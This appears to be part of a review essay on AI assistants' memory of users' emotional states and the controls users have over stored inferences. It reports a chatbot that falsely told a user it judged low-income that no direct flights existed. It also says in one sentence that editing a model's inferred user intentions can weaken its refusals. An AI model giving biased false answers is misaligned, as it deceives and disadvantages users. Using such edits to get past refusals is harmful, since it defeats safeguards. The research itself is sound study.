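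In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated what an assistant does after such a disclosure. They built artificial users from the donated chat histories of 22 people, inserted a crisis halfway through 60 conversations, and varied how the user recovered. The assistant gave advice too early 7.4% of the time after a crisis, compared with 2.3% in calm parts of the same conversations. It might, for example, recommend long-term therapy to someone who still needed help getting through the night. It could also fall behind the user's recovery by repeating breathing exercises to someone ready to make plans.

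Openly unhelpful statements were rare, appearing in about 2% of sessions, but omissions were common. Even when simulated users later brought the crisis up again, in 31% of sessions about suicidal thoughts and 67% of those about anxiety the assistant left out support that clinicians expected. Most often it failed to follow up or to help plan the next step. The researchers tested only one assistant, Gemma 4, and other models judged most of its replies. The simulations show ways such a system can fail, but they can't establish whether those failures would harm anyone's health.

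### Bringing up a past difficulty

Following up on someone's earlier mood can be unwelcome. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed people who use AI companions about what they wanted the companions to remember. One woman was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another participant thought a week was long enough for an assistant to remember a bad mood, if it had to remember it at all. Yet participants also liked being remembered. One praised a companion for asking whether her latest batch of jasmine had dried. The companion had picked up something they had been doing together without announcing that it remembered.

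Some participants in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) also had mixed reactions to what an assistant remembered. Seven were glad when it remembered information about their disability or body, because they didn't have to explain it again. One of them liked that it used a stored body weight when discussing medication doses, but was tired of its repeated warnings about benefits. In both studies, reminders helped when they saved effort or continued something the user still cared about, but even accurate ones hurt when they returned to something the user had finished with.

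Guo and colleagues used their interviews to write instructions for a model. Before using a memory, the model should check that the memory is still true, that the user would permit its use, that it adds something, that the timing is right, and that the model is not reading more into it than the user said. In one test, a user who had worried for weeks about an exam wanted to celebrate after it went well. With only brief instructions, DeepSeek suggested setting aside the sleeplessness and the fear of failing, which brought them back up. With the fuller instructions, it congratulated the user and suggested a meal or a film.

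An assistant can also be too restrained. Another user mentioned sleeping badly because of "that thing", and the assistant had information about two current worries, a delayed project and a lease. Following the fuller instructions, Grok named neither and asked the user to explain. Two language models acting as judges preferred the ordinary reply, which suggested the project and the lease as possible causes. Across 400 comparisons, one judge favoured the fuller instructions by 15 percentage points and the other by 23, but they often disagreed, and no users rated the replies.

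The clinicians who advised Min and colleagues counted a missing follow-up as a failure, while the woman at karaoke found a follow-up intrusive. They were considering different situations, since a suicidal crisis justifies a check-in that a low mood doesn't. An assistant has to use what someone has written to tell a crisis from a low mood, often after they have changed the subject. If it guesses wrong, it may neglect someone in crisis or intrude on someone who isn't. It could reduce these risks by asking during the first conversation whether the person would like it to raise the matter again.

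## User controls and other safeguards

Shin and colleagues end their discussion of situation graphs by demanding that users "retain control over how inferred states inform adaptation", but their paper proposes no control that would achieve this. The demand also covers only how a system uses its inferences, so a system could meet it without letting users see, correct or prevent the inferences themselves.

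Researchers and companies have since suggested controls for the earlier stages too, but very few have tested them on the people whose feelings the system infers.

### Before a system infers anything

A model that runs on a woman's own phone can read her messages without sending them to a company. If the company has no copy, the messages can't be sold in its bankruptcy. Ding and colleagues kept teenagers' messages on secure project computers for similar reasons, but they note that these protections don't settle what a model should conclude from the messages. An assistant on the woman's phone can still wrongly classify her as depressed and hold back her invitations. Local processing also protects her less on a device that someone else controls, such as a work laptop.

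Synthetic data, such as the invented life of Elise Navarro, protects privacy only during research, because an assistant for a real person has to read that person's messages. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic traces lack some of the noise of real ones, so a company that tested only on synthetic data would miss some mistakes until customers used its product.

Rewriting a message relies on the user's own effort, and people in Wang and colleagues' experiment hid the revealing detail only 28% of the time. Monteiro and colleagues argue that limiting the input can reduce the information available to a system but can't control what it infers from the rest.

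A company can refuse to keep certain kinds of information regardless of a user's settings, which protects people who never open them. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users can choose whether Claude remembers sensitive topics, and those who allow it are notified each time it saves something about one. Even then, Claude doesn't store government identification numbers, criminal history or immigration status.

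How well such a rule works depends on what it covers. A ban on storing immigration status achieves little if the system can still record that someone has a visa interview in March. Because the ban covers only storage, the model may also still infer the person's status during the chat and act on it. Broad bans, meanwhile, block things that some users want. Monteiro's participants were most protective of inferences about relationships, but they differed so much within each category that the researchers advise against banning whole categories and suggest restricting some by default and letting users override the restriction.

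### Letting a system leave a blank

A system that reads someone's messages can still decline to draw a conclusion. Ding and colleagues propose that it separate what it observed, what it inferred and what remains unknown. For a teenager whose friends had offered help, it would report the offers, give "feels supported" as one possible interpretation, and say that the messages don't show whether the help felt adequate. Before making a prediction, it would check whether the evidence shows who did what to whom, when, and how the person judged it. If the evidence fell short, the system would leave the question open or ask.

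Telling a model to consider its uncertainty is not enough to produce this behaviour. Several models in Ding's study identified missing evidence but still predicted a low score.

Models also rarely abstain when given the option. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, gave models a person's past decisions about sharing data and asked them to predict that person's answer to a new request. The models could reply "undetermined". Across 5,000 requests about smart speakers, GPT-5 did so 79 times and Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, did so once. Abstaining more often would have made sense, because when GPT-5 had to answer every request, its F1 for requests that people approved was .86 where the researchers' rules could derive an answer from the past decisions, but .60 on the other 1,190.

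A developer could take the choice away from the model by setting a threshold. Suppose recording a true inference brings a benefit B, recording a false one has a cost C, and recording nothing has neither. Recording is worthwhile only if

confidence > C / (B + C)

If recording a false claim about someone's feelings does four times as much harm as recording a true one does good, the confidence threshold is 80%, and the system leaves out "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick", which has a confidence of 78%. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 50% and the system records the claim. This rule works only if confidence values match how often claims are true, and those in Shaikh and colleagues' General User Model did not.

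Asking the person avoids the arithmetic, but a question like "Did you feel pressured?" may put the idea into her head, and frequent questions would be tiresome. Ding and colleagues say their proposals still need evaluation, so nobody yet knows how many blanks or questions people would tolerate.

### Evidence links, corrections and expiry dates

Users need to know where a stored claim came from before they can judge it. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, each inference linked to its source messages. Participants used these links to tell invented claims from ones that misread the context, and to decide what to correct. Some errors are obvious once the user sees the source. In one case, another person who shared the account had written the messages, and in another, the system had mistaken a class assignment for a lasting research interest.

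A link helps less when the error comes from the model's general knowledge, as it might with the claim about work pressure. A better explanation would also state the assumption that people who offer to work while ill feel pressured, so she could reply that it doesn't apply to her.

A system also needs a rule for what may enter the record. In *Private Etymology*, Ueno (2026) designed one for the private jokes and symbols that people develop with an AI companion, such as a raccoon emoji that comes to mean "this can't be helped". The full design keeps a history of who proposed each meaning and whether the other side accepted, revised or rejected it. In the prototype, a language model sorts the conversational evidence into fixed types, and ordinary code then decides whether to update the symbol. The model's confidence or suggestion is not enough to justify an update.

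The same division would suit inferred states. Code could require evidence from several separate weeks before a system recorded a habit, which would have stopped the General User Model from marking an inference as certain after two sightings of ice cream recipes. The language model could still misclassify the evidence, for instance by labeling a sarcastic "sure, whatever" as agreement. Ueno's prototype implements only the admission step, and the paper presents the wider design as a proposal.

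Monteiro and colleagues say users should be able to correct or retract false claims already in the record, restrict true ones they want to keep private, and let claims about passing moments expire. Their participants asked for similar things. One wanted information that was useful only in a particular chat to disappear afterwards, and another objected that a single mention could become "a large core memory".

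Expiry dates suit inferences about mood better than any other kind, because most moods end without the person saying so. But the right date is hard to choose. Two days was too long for the woman at karaoke, yet an assistant that deleted its record of a bereavement after a week would be worse than one that never had one. Expired inferences can also remain stored. The General User Model ranks statements lower in searches as they age but keeps them, so a later owner of the data could still read them.

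### A separate field for feelings

A recorded feeling is easier to correct if the system stores it separately from the facts around it. Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026) suggest doing this in *Memory Canonicalization*, but their reason is that two language models can interpret the same stored memory differently. Their software rewrites each memory once before storing it, making dates and conditions explicit, separating unrelated facts, and moving any emotion into fields for valence, intensity and topic.

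One example is a note recording that a user's dog died last month, that the user seemed upset, and that moving Tuesday's appointment was fine. The software would turn this into two memories. The dog's death gets a negative valence, an intensity of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the topic "pet loss / grief". The appointment gets a neutral valence and an intensity of 0.05. An empty field means the software made no assessment, which is different from assessing the feeling as neutral.

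Someone who mentions that her dog has died has not necessarily agreed to a permanent, searchable score for her grief. Vadnere and Lonarkar therefore recommend asking for separate consent to store the emotional fields and to remember facts. They also want users to be able to review, correct or delete those fields separately from the facts. She could then delete the 0.7 score for grief but keep the fact that her dog died, so that the assistant wouldn't suggest a new lead.

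The pilot, which used 176 invented memories and three models, did not establish that the fields made models more consistent. On the 86 memories with emotional content, the models' agreement score for emotion rose from .682 with the original notes to .732 with the full treatment (p = .010). But the researchers made six comparisons. With six independent tests and no real effects, the chance that at least one would pass the usual .05 threshold is 1 − .95⁶, or 26%. The strictest common correction divides the threshold by six, giving .0083, which the result narrowly misses. The result was also not significant under the two less strict corrections they tried. Agreement about facts barely changed.

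Even with a clearer result, agreement between assistants would be a poor measure of success, because they could also agree by relying on a record that is, in the researchers' phrase, "wrong but consistent". Suppose the dog had been in pain for months and its owner mainly felt relief. Three assistants that read "negative, 0.7" in the record would all offer condolences, whereas one of them might have asked how she was if it had seen only the original note. The fields would also make it easier for an advertiser with access to find everyone who is grieving. The pilot involved no real users, so it provides no evidence on how many would consent to the fields or correct them.

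### Deciding who may use an inference

People often object more to who receives an inference than to the inference being made, so Monteiro and colleagues recommend permissions that specify both a recipient and a purpose. One participant wanted OpenAI to ask every time before sharing anything with a third party. But constant requests wear people down until they approve everything, which Flemings and colleagues call privacy fatigue.

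The ARIEL system tries to answer a request on the user's behalf when her past decisions already determine the answer. It describes each request by the parameters of contextual integrity. A language model then uses the user's past decisions and its own general knowledge to rank, for that user, types of data by sensitivity, senders by authority, recipients by trust, and purposes or conditions by how well they protect her. One participant's ranking of data ran from public information at level 1 to health data at level 6.

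When a new request R arrives, ARIEL looks for past requests R′ that differ from it in at most one parameter, and applies two rules:

- approve R if the user approved R′ and R ranks no higher than R′; and
- refuse R if the user refused R′ and R ranks no lower than R′.

Someone who gave a bank her full social security number to open an account would presumably give it part of the number for the same purpose. If several past decisions apply, ARIEL follows the majority. If none applies or they are evenly split, it asks the user.

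Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two existing surveys, one about smart speakers and one about student records. For each person, 60 answers served as past decisions and 10 as new requests. They report that ARIEL cut the error in F1 for approved requests by up to 40.6% compared with simply showing a model the past decisions. That comparison favours ARIEL, because it skipped many more of the hard requests. They also scored the simple method on only the requests that ARIEL decided, which is a fairer test.

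| Survey and model | Requests ARIEL decided | Simple method, all requests | Simple method, requests ARIEL decided | ARIEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart speakers, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | .818 | .870 | .872 |
| Smart speakers, GPT-5 | 76% | .790 | .857 | .874 |
| Smart speakers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | .814 | .865 | .866 |
| Student records, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | .699 | .787 | .841 |
| Student records, GPT-5 | 53% | .740 | .820 | .848 |
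| Student records, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | .754 | .818 | .840 |

On smart speakers, nearly all of ARIEL's improvement came from choosing which requests to answer. Its rules helped more with student records. Choosing which requests to answer is still valuable, because the models failed to do this well when they could reply "undetermined". ARIEL also records which past decision led to each answer, so a user can check it. It helped the small Gemma model most, which matters for anyone who wants these decisions made on a phone.

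Flemings and colleagues examined 20 of ARIEL's mistakes. Ten came from a faulty ranking, often because a recipient such as a housemate had appeared only once or twice in past decisions. Five came from placing an item at the wrong level. In the other five, people had contradicted themselves, as when someone refused to share bank details for a transaction but agreed to share them for no stated purpose. ARIEL also can't detect when someone has changed their mind, and it has little data on new users.

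Inferred states would cause another problem, because ARIEL's description of a request doesn't include whether the user stated the information or a system guessed it. Neither survey covered inferred states either. Suppose a woman lets her assistant tell a clinic's booking service about her fever. The same service then asks about her mental health for the same purpose, and the assistant has inferred that she is probably depressed. Both items could be classified as level 6, in which case the first rule would let the assistant share its guess about depression because she had approved sharing the fever. A system like this would need to treat inferences as a separate type of data, and preferably ask the user about each one.

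A simpler permission would let a user stop an assistant from adapting to her moods while still keeping a record of them. She might want to show the record to a therapist but not want the assistant to become gentler on bad days. This control would meet Shin and colleagues' demand most directly. One of Monteiro's participants found relevant advertisements less intrusive than a chatbot "changing how it talks to you", perhaps because an advertisement is visible. But a switch that only blocks the assistant's access to the record wouldn't stop it from adapting to what she is typing now.

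### User models that people can open

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, has argued since the 1990s that software's models of its users should be "scrutable", meaning that users can examine, understand and correct them. Her early software modelled, for example, which text editor commands a person knew. It stored each piece of evidence with its source and drew a conclusion only when an application requested one. If a user said she knew a command but her behaviour suggested otherwise, the model kept both pieces of evidence, and a rule could give priority to her statement.

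*Mind Modeling* (2026) applies a similar principle to mental states. It proposes that a system keep several explicit hypotheses about what a user believes, wants and feels, revise them as evidence arrives, and use them to explain its decisions. For the sick-leave note, the system could keep "feels pressured", "likes the client" and "wants a promotion" as separate hypotheses, which would preserve the uncertainty that is lost in a situation graph.

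Kay's models were readable because programmers had written their categories. A language model also represents its user during a conversation, but in patterns of numbers called activations, which nobody wrote. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed how to read an open model's representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, using Llama 2, but did not do so for emotions.

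They first generated 13,900 conversations with invented users whose characteristics they had specified. For each characteristic they then trained probes, simple classifiers that calculate

p = σ(θ · x)

where x is a list of 5,120 activations, θ is a list of learned weights, and σ squeezes the weighted sum into a value between 0 and 1. The dashboard displayed the results beside the chat. To change the model's impression, the software added a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations in ten of the model's layers. For each characteristic the team asked 30 questions under opposite settings, and GPT-4 could match the answers to the settings at least 93% of the time.

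Some of the effects would be hard to discover any other way. The chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that no direct flights existed.

Nineteen people tried the dashboard. After six turns of conversation, it was right about their age group, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Always guessing "adult, college-educated woman" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 had a degree, at least 17 were in the "adult" age group, and 11 were women. Averaged over all turns, the dashboard was less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%).

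The dashboard was more useful for understanding the chatbot than for understanding the user. One man kept getting suggestions of dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. The classification was wrong, but it explained the suggestions and gave him the information he needed to change them. Nearly half of the participants used the controls to uncover biased replies. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match who she was.

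Participants strongly wanted to see the model's impression of them (6.1 out of 7), but five found seeing it uncomfortable. The sample was small and almost entirely academic or technical, and no one used the dashboard for more than one session.

Researchers have since extended the method. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a way to read and edit what models infer about users in natural conversations. It found that changing what a model infers about a user's intentions can weaken its refusals, so a company couldn't safely let users edit everything. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes "Latent Mirror", which would let a user ask why an assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and then suppress the assumption behind those suggestions. Such tools need access to a model's activations, so users of commercial chatbots depend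 on the company to provide them.

Transparency can also reassure people without changing what they do. *Neural Transparency* (2025) gave people who were designing a chatbot a chart of its likely personality, based on its activations. They trusted the system more than people without the chart did, but revised their designs in much the same way. The chart described the chatbot, so a dashboard about the user might have a different effect. Still, a company could gain users' trust with a control panel that few of them use.

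### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users control

Commercial chatbots let users control what the system stores in memory and reuses, but not what it infers about them during a chat.

ChatGPT draws on saved memories, which last until the user deletes them, and on information from past chats, which OpenAI says can change as ChatGPT updates its selection of useful details. Depending on the account, a user may have a list of saved memories or a written summary. AI Toolbox, a third-party guide checked against OpenAI's help pages in September 2026, reports that users can correct the summary, mark an item "Don't mention this again" and check the sources shown under a personalised reply. The summary may not include everything ChatGPT can draw on. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user objected that the old list had worked as a set of explicit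 settings.

Claude sorts its memory into topics that users can edit, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. The feature is on by default for individual subscribers, while account owners decide whether it is available in organisations.

Google launched Gemini's Personal Intelligence in January 2026 as an optional feature that draws on services such as Gmail and Google Photos. The company said that Gemini would try to indicate which sources it had used and that users could correct it in conversation or regenerate a reply without personalisation. It also warned that Gemini might make wrong inferences, such as concluding from hundreds of photographs taken at a golf course that a man loves golf, when he is there out of love for his son, who plays.

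Private chat modes differ in what they store and what they can draw on. Claude's incognito chats don't enter its memory or the user's chat history, but Anthropic keeps them for 30 days by default, according to its *Use incognito chats*. A temporary chat in ChatGPT creates no memories, but according to AI Toolbox it can still use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message.

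Users can see some inferences, but these aren't labeled as inferences. A summary or topic can contain conclusions as well as facts, and someone who reads "prefers low-pressure plans" may not remember whether she ever said so. ChatGPT's source list and Gemini's references come closest to the evidence links in Monteiro's tool. Monteiro and colleagues recommend giving users a confidence value, a link to the evidence and a choice of recipients for each inference. None of the controls that the three companies describe matches this, and they mostly apply to entries, topics, chats or whole accounts.

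### One wrong inference, stage by stage

Suppose the woman who wrote the sick-leave note offered to send the handoff because she likes the client, so the claim that she feels work pressure is wrong.

The early safeguards would do little for her. A model running on her own phone could make the same mistake. She could leave the handoff out of the note, but her manager needs to know about it. If she had forbidden inferences about her health, the system might drop the fever but keep the claim about pressure, which it could classify as work. Monteiro's tool gave that claim a sensitivity score of 84%, so a rule based on sensitivity would be more likely to catch it than one based on topic.

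At the next stage, a system that followed Ding and colleagues' proposal would list the fever and the offer as observed, the pressure as inferred, and her reason for offering as unknown. It could then ask, as an editor might anyway, "Do you want to offer the handoff, or shall I leave it out?" Her answer, perhaps "keep it, I don't want to let Priya down", would improve the note and correct the inference before the system stored it.

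Without that question, the claim goes into the record at 78%, and the assistant holds back the message about a changed deadline. She has no reason to look for the claim until she misses the deadline. If the assistant's decision linked to the claim, and the claim to her note, she could find and reject the claim within a minute. Without those links, she would have to search several hundred entries, if the product showed them at all.

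Rejecting the claim doesn't necessarily remove it from a merged statement such as "finds it hard to say no at work". Software could recalculate that statement only if it had kept links between the statement and its evidence. Permissions would have limited the damage by keeping the claim from advertisers and other apps. Switching off adaptation would prevent further missed messages but wouldn't recover the one already missed.

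In this case, one question at the start would have done more good than all the later controls combined, because she was present, the subject was already under discussion and the question was useful to her. A system that draws an inference overnight from a year of messages has no such opportunity to ask.

### Effort, repetition and exposure

Most of these controls take users' time, and a system can draw hundreds of inferences about one person. Monteiro and colleagues leave open how to balance reviewing every prompt, which is tiring, with setting lasting preferences, which saves effort but ignores each prompt's context. ARIEL reduces the burden, but it left 24% of the smart-speaker requests and about 45% of the student-record requests undecided. Someone whose assistant received 20 such requests a day would still have to answer about five to nine of them. Defaults therefore matter more than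 settings, because they also cover people who never answer.

Deleted inferences can return. OpenAI tells users that deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories saved from it, so they have to delete both to remove something fully. It also says that if a user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in her history. Memory Canonicalization has the same weakness because it keeps the original text, and software could recalculate a deleted emotional score from that text. For example, a woman who deleted the inference "work pressure" in March could find it again in June after another fever.

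After a user deletes an inference, deleting the source messages would help keep it from coming back, but she may want to keep them. The system could instead store her rejection, for example as "don't infer that this user feels pressured at work". This stops the inference from coming back, but it also leaves a permanent note of a sensitive subject, and anyone who read it might wonder why she had objected. That is probably acceptable for most everyday inferences. For suicidal thoughts or sexual orientation, some people would rather risk having to delete the inference again.

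The control panel creates a similar difficulty because it gathers claims that were scattered over years of messages or didn't exist at all. A jealous partner with access to a user's unlocked phone could read the panel instead of searching her chats. OpenAI lets parents manage supported memory controls on ChatGPT accounts linked to their own, which could inhibit a teenager who uses the chatbot to think through something she isn't ready to discuss at home. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study pointed out that correcting the panel can also be unpleasant, since a poor user would have to set her own socioeconomic status to "low".

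Hiding the panel doesn't fully solve this. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an outsider can form hypotheses about a user from the choices an agent makes for her, leaving out whatever her request specified. If she asks only for "a table for two" and the assistant keeps choosing quiet restaurants with no bar, the people it deals with may guess why. A password on the panel would keep the jealous partner from seeing an inference, but keeping it from the restaurant would require limits on how the assistant uses it.
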